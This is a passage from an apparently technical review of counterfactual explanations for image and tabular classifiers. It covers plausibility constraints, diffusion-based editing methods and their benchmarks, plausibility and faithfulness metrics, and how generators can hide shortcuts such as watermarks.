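The 10,000-pixel classifier's score depends on a single weighted sum, so even a large change to the image leaves the score unchanged if its effects on that sum cancel out. Redrawing 200 pixels at full contrast, 100 that raise the score and 100 that lower it, still leaves the dog at −1.0. Of the 10,000 independent directions in which an image can change, only one affects the score. A patient artist could repaint the dog as a cat without changing the score by balancing every stroke that raised it with one that lowered it.

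Deep networks respond to more than one direction, but they too can miss changes that matter to people. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues reported that they could alter what almost any image showed, including its class, without changing the network's internal activations. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues found that defences against invisible changes can make networks worse at detecting meaningful ones. They made small changes that led people to assign an image to a different class, but classifiers proven robust to changes of that size kept the old label.

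A guarantee of this kind can force a classifier to make mistakes because of how it measures the size of a change. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits, given images of 10,000 pixels, is guaranteed to give the same label to every image within an L2 distance of 10 from a particular 3. Adding a thin pen stroke of 100 pixels at full contrast changes the image by exactly 10. If that stroke closes the open side of the 3 and makes it an 8, the classifier must still label it "3". A radius of 5 would exclude the stroke and still cover a change of 0.01 to every pixel, which is a distance of 1. But a change of 0.1 to every pixel, after which people can still read the digit as a 3, is also a distance of exactly 10, so no radius can cover that change and exclude the stroke.

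The altered 3 is an ideal near miss for teaching a classifier, because it differs from a 3 only in the one stroke that matters. A search for counterfactuals will never return it, because the classifier still labels it a 3 and the search returns only inputs that get a different label. Someone who suspects that a model doesn't respond to such a difference has to draw the stroke herself and see whether the label changes.

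## How do methods keep a counterfactual close to real data?

A search for the nearest flip can end far from anything real, as it did with the GPA of 8.4. Thibault Laugel and colleagues found domains in which 30% of the explanations from such searches fell outside the distribution of the data, according to Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*. An obvious remedy is to search only among realistic inputs. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, wrote this as one extra condition:

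$$\arg\min_{x'}\; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x')=y' \;\text{ and }\; p(x')>\gamma$$

Here p(x′) is how likely an input like x′ is among real cases, and γ is a threshold that the designer sets. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) illustrate the effect in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* with two paths across the decision boundary. The longer path stays inside the data manifold, the region where real examples lie. The shorter one leaves the manifold, so the condition rules it out.

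For the bank that records each income twice, as u and v, a tiny gap between the two figures was enough to turn a refusal into an approval under the odd rule, u + 100(u − v) ≥ 0.3. No real applicant has such a gap, so p is zero at the altered point and the condition excludes it. The smallest change still allowed is to raise both figures to 0.3. Under the same condition, the sensible rule, u ≥ 0.3, leads to the same advice, so the advice is realistic but can't be used to tell which rule the bank uses.

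Nobody knows p for loan applicants or photographs, so every method has to substitute something for it. p also has to describe the target class, because a plausible counterfactual must be likely among real members of that class. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) gives the example of a house that a model values below £500,000. Adding bedrooms without increasing the floor area takes the valuation above that figure. The altered house is still fairly close to houses in general, but it doesn't resemble the ones worth more than £500,000, which have more space.

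### Real cases and the paths between them

The most literal way to meet the condition is to return a case that exists. The algorithm goes through the dataset D and picks the closest input that the classifier puts in the other class:

$$\arg\min_{x_i\in D}\; d(x,x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_i)=y'$$

This case is called the nearest unlike neighbour, and Delaney and colleagues place its use among the earliest methods in the field. Like Jodie, the near miss for "grandfather", it is a real individual, so it can't be impossible.

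When the counterfactual must be a real case, it may not be a close one. If the nearest approved applicant differs from a refused applicant in income, savings, age and job, the refused applicant can't tell which difference mattered. This may be the usual situation, since Keane and Smyth (2020) showed in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* that many commonly used datasets contain few good counterfactuals. They therefore reuse the good pairs that do exist. If two applicants in the data have different outcomes and differ only in the length of the loan, the method can construct a counterfactual for a new applicant by changing only the loan length. This let them explain more cases, but the counterfactual is again a constructed case, which may not match any real person.

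A real case can also be an oddity, such as one approved applicant with a strange profile and nobody similar nearby. *FACE* (2019), short for Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations, therefore looks for a counterfactual in a dense region that a chain of real cases connects to the original. The algorithm builds a graph with the training cases as nodes, as *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) describes. It removes the links that break conditions set by the user, then finds the cheapest route with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths. In simplified form, a route through cases x⁽¹⁾, x⁽²⁾ and so on costs

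$$\sum_i w\bigl(p(m_i)\bigr)\; d\bigl(x^{(i)},x^{(i+1)}\bigr)$$

where m_i is the midpoint of a hop and the weight w grows as the density there falls. Strictly, the cost should take in the density along the whole hop. In practice FACE uses the midpoint or a substitute that doesn't need the density, according to *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025).

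If w is 1 divided by the density, a single hop of length 0.5 over a gap with density 0.1 has a weighted length of 5. Three hops of length 0.25 through a region with density 1 have a total weighted length of 0.75, so FACE would take the three hops even though that route is 50% longer.

The detour can put the counterfactual farther from the original. The graph's memory use also grows with the square of the number of cases, so 100,000 applicants would need a table of ten billion entries. For this reason, the experiments in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* used only a fraction of the data, which left fewer real cases to build paths from.

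### Penalties and prototypes

The nearest real photograph from the other class would usually show a different animal in a different place. Most image methods therefore edit the original and penalise edits that a second network scores as unrealistic.

The Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM), from *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018), uses an autoencoder for this. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses an input into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the input from the code. After training on real examples it rebuilds similar inputs well and strange ones badly, so its error can serve as a rough measure of strangeness. CEM looks for things missing from the input whose addition would change the class. With δ as the change, it minimises

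$$c\,L_{\text{pred}}+\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2+\gamma\,\|x+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

L_pred is the prediction loss, the next two terms keep the change sparse and small, and the last is the autoencoder's error. Here γ is a weight instead of a threshold, so Joshi and colleagues' strict condition becomes one penalty among several. The method can therefore still select an unrealistic image if the change is small enough.

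In an example from Van Looveren and Klaise, this objective changed a handwritten 5 into an image that the classifier labelled "3" but that still looked like a 5. The autoencoder rebuilt it as a clear 5. The penalty doesn't prevent this because the autoencoder was trained on all ten digits, so a slightly altered 5 counts as an ordinary digit even though it doesn't look like an ordinary 3.

They add a term that pulls the image towards the target class:

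$$L_{\text{proto}}=\theta\,\|\mathrm{ENC}(x+\delta)-\mathrm{proto}_j\|_2^2, \qquad \mathrm{proto}_j=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{ENC}(x_k^{\,j})$$

ENC is the encoder and θ sets the strength of the pull. For each class, the algorithm averages the codes of the K training images whose codes are closest to the original's. Its target is the closest average outside the original class. With K = 5, as in the digit experiments, this prototype is typical only of the part of the class nearest the original, whereas a prototype is normally a typical, central member of the whole class. Where no encoder is available, the method instead pulls the input towards a single nearby real case from another class, which is very like a nearest unlike neighbour.

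Van Looveren and Klaise generated 1,500 counterfactuals for MNIST digits with each version of the objective. The plain search took 13.1 seconds on average, the version with the autoencoder penalty 8.4 and the version with the prototype term 3.1. Their average scores on IM1, a plausibility ratio on which lower is better, were 1.56, 1.36 and 1.16 respectively. Dropping the prediction loss and keeping only the prototype and distance terms improved the score slightly, to 1.10. In that version the classifier still labels the training images behind the prototypes and is used after each step to check whether the label has changed, but it no longer steers the search directly, so the result may reveal less about the classifier.

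The plain search still made the sparsest changes. The reason is clearest in a second dataset, which describes the cell nuclei in breast tumours by the mean, error and worst value of ten measurements. There, the prototype term tended to change several values of the same measurement together. This is more realistic than changing one value alone, because the mean radius should usually rise when the worst radius does. But changing more than one feature also makes the counterfactual a worse near miss.

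Other researchers got weaker results from the prototype method. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) ran it with the default settings of the software library where Van Looveren and Klaise had published it. They expected its images to fall between those of a plain search and those of a generative model, but most looked no better than the plain search's. Better settings might have improved the results, but the gains on MNIST don't carry over automatically.

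### Searching among the images a generator can draw

A penalty leaves every combination of pixels open to the search. Joshi and colleagues' REVISE algorithm instead allows only images that a generative model can produce. The model is usually a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder trained so that new codes, and not just the codes of training examples, decode into realistic inputs. The space of codes is called the latent space. With G as the decoder, the search is

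$$\min_z\; \ell\bigl(f(G(z)),\,y'\bigr)+\lambda\, d\bigl(x,\,G(z)\bigr)$$

where ℓ is the prediction loss and λ now weights the distance. The search varies the code z and never touches the pixels directly.

*Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023) uses REVISE to turn a handwritten 9 into a 4. A person with an eraser would know what to do: rub out the top of the 9. The algorithm proceeds like this:

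1. The encoder compresses the 784 brightness values of the 9 into a much shorter code.
2. The decoder draws an image from the code. At the start this is an approximate copy of the 9.
3. The classifier labels the drawing. The algorithm calculates how a small change to each number in the code would affect the probability of "4" and the distance from the original image.
4. It moves the code a small step in the direction that lowers the total loss, and the decoder draws again. If the decoder is good, whole strokes begin to shift, and the line that closes the top of the 9 can fade.
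5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the classifier labels the drawing "4".

With an expressive VAE, the search turned a 9 into a convincing 4. With a weak VAE and the same classifier, it produced an image that didn't flip the label. The search works to the extent that the decoder can draw a 4 but not a 9 with a faint pattern on it. *Clarity* (2022) also found that REVISE generally produced better and less noisy images than pixel searches did, though some were still unrealistic.

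REVISE gives up sparsity, because changing one number in the code can affect the whole image. Joshi and colleagues tested it on credit data. For a client who was likely to default, a method by Berk Ustun and colleagues proposed only raising the latest payment from 80 to 6,010 and changing marital status. REVISE, applied to a neural network, changed seven columns by less extreme amounts. But it put the largest bill of the last six months at about 1,549 and the latest bill at about 2,060, a contradiction that Joshi and colleagues point out. The generator had learned roughly how bills vary together, but nothing forced the largest bill to be at least as large as the latest one.

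Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, object to the extra model because it takes work to build and may not suit complex data. They use the classifier's own uncertainty instead, reasoning that a classifier should be unsure about inputs unlike its training data. Their method needs access to the classifier's internals. It also depends on the classifier actually being unsure about such inputs, and the networks that labelled static "cat" with more than 90% confidence were not.

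### Adding noise and removing it again

For photographs, the field has largely moved from VAEs to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. During training, the model receives images mixed with random noise ε:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

As t rises, ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0, and noise gradually replaces the picture x. A network learns to remove the noise a little at a time, filling in detail typical of its training images.

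To make a counterfactual, the algorithm adds noise only up to a middle level, so that the layout of the photograph survives. It then removes the noise in steps, and shifts each step in a direction that lowers a loss L:

$$z_{t-1}\sim\mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu(z_t)-\Sigma(z_t)\,\nabla L,\;\Sigma(z_t)\bigr)$$

The network supplies the mean μ and variance Σ of an ordinary denoising step. L contains the classifier's loss for the target class and penalties for moving away from the original. If the target class is "smiling", for instance, the classifier's gradient pushes the image towards a smile, while the denoiser pulls it back towards a natural face.

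DiME, which Guillaume Jeanneret, Loïc Simon and Frédéric Jurie published in 2022, was the first method of this kind. Classifiers learn from clean images and can't be trusted on noisy ones, so at every step DiME finishes the denoising, runs the classifier on the clean result, and then returns to the noisy image. If it starts 60 steps from the end, this takes about 60 + 59 + … + 1, or roughly 1,800, denoising passes instead of 60. The same three researchers published ACE in 2023, which begins with an adversarial attack. A diffusion model turns the attack's pattern into a more natural change, and a mask then limits the edit to the areas that changed most.

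The methods of 2026 mostly try to reduce computation and limit the edit to part of the image. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the clean image in one pass. Used alone, this shortcut changed the classifier's decision for only 55.2% of images in a task of making faces smile. Stronger guidance from the classifier raised that to 100% but left visible flaws. *MaskDiME* therefore adds two masks, recalculated at every step, that allow edits only where the classifier's gradient is largest. For smiles, the wider mask starts from the top 5% of pixels, and everything outside it follows the original photograph.

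*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mixes the photograph with noise once, at 60% picture to 40% noise, instead of using a sequence of falling noise levels. It then refines that mixture up to 15 times, using a different kind of generator that predicts the clean image in one pass. The process stops as soon as the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.85, which keeps the edit from growing further.

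CLEAR works in a latent space, as REVISE does, and addresses the conflict between the two pushes. At each step the generator moves in some direction v, and the classifier pushes in a direction u that may partly oppose it. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, split u into a part along v and a part at right angles to it, and shrink only the part that opposes v:

$$\hat u=u_\perp+(1-\beta)\,u_\parallel, \qquad \beta=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{-\cos(u,v)}{0.5},\,0,\,1\right)$$

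If v points along (1, 0) and u is (−1, 2), the cosine is −0.45 and β is 0.89, so the push becomes about (−0.11, 2). Deleting the part of u that opposes v entirely cut the flip rate on smiles from 99.6% to 95.6%, and leaving it at full strength made the images less realistic. CLEAR then copies the original pixels back outside the edited region, because the decoder would otherwise alter them slightly.

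The table gives flip rates, followed by FID, a realism score on which lower is better. CelebA and the sharper CelebA-HQ are sets of celebrity portraits. The last column shows results for turning sorrel horses into zebras and back in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. RCSB, from *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024), restricts the edit to a fixed region.

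| Method | CelebA, smile | CelebA-HQ, smile | ImageNet, sorrel–zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME (2022) | 97.2%, 3.17 | 97.0%, 18.1 | 0%, 222.9 |
| ACE, L1 version (2023) | 97.6%, 1.27 | 95.0%, 3.21 | 47.0%, 84.5 |
| RCSB (2024) | 99.8%, 2.98 | 98.9%, 3.04 | 94.7%, 8.0 |
| MaskDiME (2026) | 100%, 0.71 | 99.4%, 2.51 | 99.7%, 32.5 |
| FiRe (2026) | 100%, 0.69 | 99.9%, 1.98 | no result |
| CLEAR (2026) | no result | 99.6%, 2.18 | 99.9%, 24.3 |

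Measured by flip rate, the task of changing smiles was already close to solved in 2022. Progress since then is clearer on the horse task, which requires adding stripes to a whole body and on which DiME never succeeded. RCSB fails more often on this task than the newer methods, but its images score as more realistic. CLEAR, the later of two papers by Zeng and colleagues, omits the earlier one, FiRe, from its comparison, although FiRe does slightly better on the CelebA-HQ smiles.

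Generating counterfactuals has become much faster. MaskDiME is more than 30 times as fast as DiME. FiRe is roughly three times as fast as MaskDiME and made 1,000 CelebA counterfactuals in 6.37 minutes. But it needs a new generator for each dataset, and training the one for CelebA took 20.4 hours on four graphics processors. CLEAR uses pretrained generators, and on CelebA-HQ it ran 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58.1 times as fast as DiME.

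An adversarial attack can also reach a flip rate near 100%, so a high rate alone doesn't show that a method makes meaningful edits. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, therefore trained a second network from scratch to imitate the classifier, and counted a flip only if both networks gave the altered image the target label. An attack on one network's weights should not usually fool the other. On a classifier of blond hair, DiME scored 20.0% by this count and ACE 26.5%, while SCE, which Bender co-developed, reached 92.0%. This was a hard case, because the classifier's training data was deliberately skewed so that hair colour and gender almost always went together. The count also doesn't distinguish edits that failed to flip the original classifier from edits that flipped it but not the second network. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that the older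 methods' high flip rates on faces all come from visible, meaningful edits. MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR have not been tested this way.

### What the plausibility scores measure

The simplest score is the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest real example, but it can favor changes that people can't see. The dog photograph with the invisible pattern is at an L2 distance of only 1 from the original, which is a real photograph. A picture repainted to show a cat would score worse because it would be much farther from every photograph in the collection. Measuring the distance only to real photographs of cats fixes this problem, but it still relies on pixel distances, which *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes as a poor match for human perception.

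The local outlier factor compares a point's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own. If an applicant is typically 4 units from her ten nearest neighbours, and they are typically 1 unit from theirs, she scores about 4, which suggests she is isolated. If they are also typically 4 units from theirs, she scores about 1, which is normal. Very high earners are far apart in most datasets, so a counterfactual among them can get a normal score even when it is far from its nearest neighbours.

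IM1, the ratio in Van Looveren and Klaise's results, uses two autoencoders, one trained only on the target class and the other only on the original class:

$$\mathrm{IM1}(x')=\frac{\|x'-\mathrm{AE}_{\text{target}}(x')\|_2^2}{\|x'-\mathrm{AE}_{\text{original}}(x')\|_2^2+\epsilon}$$

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A value below 1 means that the target-class autoencoder rebuilds the image better. The 5 that the classifier took for a 3 scored 1.81, and a readable 6 made from a 5 scored 1.04. The score ranks the two images correctly, but even the readable 6 is slightly closer to the 5s. Every version tested on MNIST also has an average above 1.

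Hvilshøj and colleagues found several weaknesses in IM1. Some classes are easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct than others, which skews the ratio. Researchers train their own autoencoders, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. Tiny adversarial changes can also get undeservedly good scores, and on more complex images the score barely distinguished three very different methods. These problems weaken the evidence for any method supported mainly by IM1, including Schut and colleagues' alternative to generative models.

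The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares two whole sets of images. A network called Inception turns each image into a list of features, and the score compares the means μ and covariances Σ of those features for real images (r) and generated ones (g):

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

An algorithm that returned every photograph unchanged would get a perfect score of 0, and one that adds invisible patterns may score close to 0. The score also ignores which counterfactual belongs to which original, so a generator could return a realistic photograph of a stranger every time and still score well.

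The problem of unchanged pixels is serious for methods that edit only a small region. A variant of FID called sFID reduces it by splitting the dataset in two, editing one half and comparing it with the untouched other half. On the CelebA-HQ smiles, DiME's FID is more than five times ACE's (18.1 against 3.21), but its sFID is only about 1.4 times as high (27.7 against 20.2). The two halves contain different people and would differ even without editing, so the sFID ratio is not a pure measure of realism either. Still, much of ACE's lead in FID probably comes from the pixels it left unchanged.

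These scores disagree because they measure different things, and none of them measures whether the image shows the class it is now assigned. Hvilshøj and colleagues propose an oracle score for this, the share of counterfactuals that a separately trained classifier labels the same way as the original one. It works on the same principle as Bender and Morik's count, and it too fails to catch an attack that fools both networks. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* recommends reporting the flip rate, an oracle score, a learned measure of visual similarity and FID together.

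The choice of reference data matters as much as the formula. *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (2022) describes counterfactual images that count as plausible when compared with an extended version of MNIST, although people wouldn't recognize them as digits. Whether people find a counterfactual believable has to be tested separately, by asking them.

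### When the search finds nothing

A search with a plausibility condition can fail to find a counterfactual. Delaney and colleagues cite a reported failure rate of 22% for REVISE on MNIST, one of the easiest image datasets. Judging by the formula, this can happen in two ways. The decoder may be unable to produce any image near the original that the classifier puts in the target class. Or, because λ is fixed, the distance term may stop the search too early, at a point where the total loss is lowest but the label hasn't changed. Wachter and colleagues' procedure avoids the second problem by raising the weight on the prediction until the label changes, but it doesn't check whether the resulting image is plausible.

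FiRe's noise setting shows the same trade-off in a modern method. With 20% noise, too much of the original face remains, and only 87.3% of the CelebA-HQ images flip. With 40% noise, 99.9% flip. At 80%, the flip rate is unchanged, but FID rises from 1.98 to 12.6 because the generator creates most of the face. The best setting for changing smiles may not suit a change that affects the whole image.

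Failures can also distort the other scores. Hvilshøj and colleagues, for example, calculate every score except the flip rate from successful counterfactuals only. This is reasonable, since a failed counterfactual explains nothing, but if REVISE finds none for 22% of the digits, these scores describe only the other 78%. If the missing digits are the badly written ones, REVISE can look better than a method that found counterfactuals for all the digits.

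## Does a counterfactual that looks real still describe the model?

REVISE and the diffusion methods use a generator to keep their counterfactuals realistic. A convincing picture of a cat may therefore show what the generator has learned about cats, even if the classifier relies on something else. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for medical scans in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. They argue that when one black box is used to explain another, it is hard to tell whether a change comes from the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's model of a typical scan or an accident of the search.

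### One 9 and three 7s

A flipped label is weak evidence that a counterfactual describes the model. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) showed this with a single digit in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. They trained a simple network on MNIST until it labelled more than 90% of unseen digits correctly, then used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The Wachter method produced an image almost indistinguishable from the 9. Schut and colleagues' method relies on the classifier's own uncertainty, which this network had not been trained to estimate reliably, and it produced an image that looks like an adversarial example. REVISE produced a much more convincing 7. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7.

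Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation matches the model's predictions. Some explanation methods approximate a complicated model with a simpler one, whose predictions can differ from the original's. A valid counterfactual always has full fidelity because the model supplies its label, so fidelity can't help us choose among the three 7s.

Altmeyer and colleagues define two further properties by the distribution that a counterfactual x′ should come from:

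$$\text{plausible:}\;\; x'\sim p(x\mid y') \qquad\qquad \text{faithful:}\;\; x'\sim p_w(x\mid y')$$

Here p is the true distribution of examples in the target class y′, and p_w is what the model with weights w has learned about that class. An ordinary classifier doesn't store such a distribution, but one can be read off its scores. Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a score for each class. The negative of the target class's score is the energy, E_w, and inputs with low energy count as likely:

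$$p_w(x\mid y')\;\propto\; e^{-E_w(x\mid y')}$$

For the bank that records each income twice, a faithful counterfactual is very different from a plausible one. The bank's odd rule was u + 100(u − v) ≥ 0.3, where u is the income on the payslips and v the income on the tax return. If the left-hand side is the score for "approve", the energy is lowest where u is 1 and v is 0, and nearly all of p_w lies within a few hundredths of that point. A faithful counterfactual is therefore someone with the highest possible income on her payslips and none on her tax return. A plausible one has both figures at 0.3. The faithful one is useless as advice, but it makes obvious a flaw in the rule that the plausible one hides.

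### Getting the realism from the classifier

Altmeyer and colleagues' own method, ECCCo (short for Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals), uses no generator. It minimises

$$L_{\text{clf}}(x',y')+\lambda_1\,d(x,x')+\lambda_2\,E_w(x'\mid y')+\lambda_3\,\Omega(x')$$

The first two terms are the usual prediction loss and distance. The energy term pulls the counterfactual towards inputs that the model itself scores as typical of the target class.

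The last term, Ω, penalises uncertainty, which ECCCo measures by conformal prediction. This technique takes labelled examples that the model didn't train on and records how far the model's probability for each true label fell short of 1. It then picks a cut-off that covers most of these shortfalls, say 95%. If the cut-off is 0.7, any label with a probability of at least 0.3 is a candidate for a new input. An input with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has one candidate, and an input with 0.55 and 0.45 has two. Ω is a smoothed version of this count, so minimising it moves the counterfactual away from inputs with more than one candidate.

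To score the results, Altmeyer and colleagues needed samples from p_w. They start from a random input and repeat a small step many times:

$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla E_w(x_j\mid y')+\epsilon\, r_j$$

Each step lowers the energy a little and adds random noise r. *Unfaithfulness* is the average distance from the counterfactual to the samples these steps produce, and *implausibility* is the counterfactual's average distance to real examples of the target class.

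They compared the methods on eight datasets and several kinds of classifier. The important contrast is between ordinary networks and joint energy models, which learn to generate examples of each class as well as classify them. The table lists unfaithfulness, then implausibility, and lower is better for both. The California Housing dataset describes house prices, and Give Me Some Credit describes borrowers. ECCCo+ is a variant of ECCCo that searches only along the main directions in which the real data vary.

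| Data and classifier | Wachter | REVISE | ECCCo | ECCCo+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing, ordinary networks | 4.04, 1.13 | 3.96, 0.58 | 3.69, 1.94 | 3.88, 1.20 |
| California Housing, joint energy models | 1.71, 0.99 | 1.39, 0.59 | 1.40, 0.69 | 1.28, 0.60 |
| Give Me Some Credit, ordinary networks | 4.10, 0.95 | 4.09, 0.63 | 3.84, 2.13 | 3.79, 1.81 |
| Give Me Some Credit, joint energy models | 1.31, 0.95 | 1.01, 0.63 | 1.20, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.70 |
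| MNIST, simple network | 0.247, 0.344 | 0.248, 0.301 | 0.243, 0.420 | 0.246, 0.306 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 (an early image network) | 0.249, 0.335 | 0.248, 0.301 | 0.248, 0.387 | 0.248, 0.310 |

With ordinary networks on the housing and credit data, ECCCo was the more faithful method, but its counterfactuals were much less plausible, about twice as far from real examples as the Wachter method's and more than three times as far as REVISE's. With joint energy models, ECCCo beat the Wachter method on both faithfulness and plausibility. Altmeyer and colleagues had expected this, since a faithful counterfactual can only be as plausible as what the model has learned. REVISE was about as faithful as ECCCo on the joint energy models, or more so, which suggests that an outside generator does little harm to faithfulness when the classifier itself has learned realistic classes.

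The table covers only counterfactuals that flipped the label. On the housing and credit data, REVISE failed to flip it in 26% to 40% of cases, while ECCCo failed in at most 1%.

The MNIST digits don't fit the pattern, since ECCCo's images were less plausible than the Wachter method's for every classifier tested, including the joint energy models (0.46 against 0.35). ECCCo+ fixed this, but by taking its directions from the data, which is a mild form of outside help. The unfaithfulness scores on MNIST also barely differ between methods, so they are weak evidence that any one method explains image classifiers more faithfully than the others. On German Credit, a second dataset about borrowers, ECCCo was no more faithful to an ordinary network than the Wachter method was (5.36 against 5.34).

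There are two reasons to be careful with the faithfulness score. First, it favours ECCCo, because ECCCo minimises energy and the score measures distance to low-energy samples. Second, a network's probabilities depend only on the differences between its class scores, so adding the same amount to every class score of an input changes its energy but not its probabilities. Two networks that give the same probabilities for every input can therefore have different faithful counterfactuals. Training a joint energy model removes much of this freedom by fitting the energies to real data. Ordinary training doesn't, so an ordinary network's p_w depends partly on aspects of its internal scores that don't affect its decisions.

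### How a generator can hide a watermark

Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize apples in photographs, and many of the apple pictures in its training set carry a photo agency's watermark. Let a be how apple-like the fruit is and m how opaque the watermark is, both from 0 to 1. The classifier computes the score 3m + a and labels a photograph "apple" when the score is at least 0.9. A photograph of a pear has a = 0.3 and no watermark, so its score must rise by 0.6 to get the label "apple".

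A search with no generator can change a pear's label to "apple" by adding a faint watermark, with m = 0.2. The shortest change by L2 distance is nearly the same, raising m by 0.18 and a by 0.06. Anyone who sees the label change when lettering appears across an obvious pear knows that something is wrong with the classifier.

If the search uses a generator trained on clean photographs, nothing it draws has a watermark, so m stays at 0 and the search has to raise a to 0.9. The pear turns into a convincing apple. The counterfactual is valid and plausible, and a viewer will correctly conclude that the classifier uses the fruit, but the explanation omits the watermark, which has three times the weight. If the classifier didn't use the fruit, the search would find no counterfactual, and that failure would be a clue. Because this classifier uses both features, the search succeeds and the viewer gets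 no such clue.

Faults like this are common enough. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, include among the well-known cases a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. *Explaining in Style* (2021) points out that standard generator training ignores the classifier, so the generator may not represent the attributes the classifier uses. The paper's remedy is to train the generator together with the classifier.

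In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched directly among pixels, without a generator, for the image within a fixed distance of the original that a classifier would most confidently give a new label. L2 distance spread changes over the background and L1 produced specks of extreme colour, so they used L1.5 as a compromise. When the target was "granny smith", an apple class in ImageNet, the search added a watermark, which they traced to a bias in the training photographs.

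Their approach works only on networks trained to resist attacks. The same search made an ordinary network highly confident without meaningfully changing the picture. The images also lose some realism. Eighteen machine-learning researchers judged that 63.1% of the L1.5 images contained meaningful features of the target class, but that only 38.2% were realistic.

A generator doesn't have to hide the fault, though. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) used a diffusion model and still got the lettering for "granny smith" on one attack-resistant network. Its counterfactuals for "tiger cat" exposed another fault, that the training pictures for this small cat include tigers. The lettering didn't appear for two other networks, Swin-TF and ConvNeXt. Their earlier training on a larger collection may have weakened the shortcut, or the diffusion model may have suppressed the lettering,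 and the pictures alone can't show which. A watermark in a counterfactual is evidence of a fault, since the classifier's label changes with it, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that the classifier has no fault.

### Counterfactuals with no training example behind them

Some counterfactuals reflect an accident of the classifier that no data support. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly labelled training example without crossing the decision boundary. Their example is a small classifier that labelled 98% of unseen points correctly. It also labelled a square pocket in the middle of its blue region red, although there were no red training examples there. A search could easily return a point in that pocket as the nearest red one. If a diagnostic tool did this,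 the physician would get an explanation that no known medical case supports.

To find such pockets, they filled the space around each test input with random points, as far out as the nearest correctly labelled example of another class. They then linked nearby flipped points into groups and checked whether each group could be extended to reach a training example. Between 29% and 81% of inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, depending on the dataset and classifier. The highest figure was for data on reoffending, where on average about 27% of the flipped points around an input were unjustified.

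Laugel and colleagues also ran three existing search methods on the riskiest inputs, where at least a quarter of the flipped points nearby were unjustified. Although pockets of unjustified points are common, the counterfactuals these methods found mostly lay outside them. On the reoffending data, at least 94% of each method's counterfactuals were justified, though on one small dataset the figure was only 63% for two of the methods.

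Justification is also a fairly weak requirement. The bank's odd rule has a straight boundary, so a straight line from any approved input to a real approved applicant never crosses it. The tiny gap between payslips and tax return therefore counts as justified. Laugel and colleagues mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples are generally justified too. They conclude that no method yet satisfactorily produces explanations faithful to both the classifier and the real data.

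### Why distance and realism aren't enough

The usual method for images is to find the smallest change that flips the label while staying on the data manifold. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that this ignores the purpose of an explanation. A classifier can have small quirks on the manifold as well as off it, so a realistic edit can exploit a quirk just as an attack does. They prefer a poor-quality image that clearly shows the features the classifier uses to a polished one that doesn't.

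They also object to making the change as small as possible. If a face is already close to the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", the smallest change may be a faint mixture of unrelated pixels. A definite change to only the mouth would be easier to understand, even though it is larger by the usual measures.

They replace the recipe with three requirements that William Swartout and Johanna Moore proposed for expert systems in 1993. Here, fidelity means that the change is realistic and the classifier responds to it strongly, so a flipped label alone is not enough. Understandability means changing only a few things that people recognise. Sufficiency means giving several different counterfactuals, because a decision can depend on more than one thing. In their example, a classifier stops labelling a person "blond" if the hair gets darker or if the person grows a beard. Someone who saw only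 the darker hair, which anyone would expect, would have no reason to suspect that the classifier was also using signs of gender.

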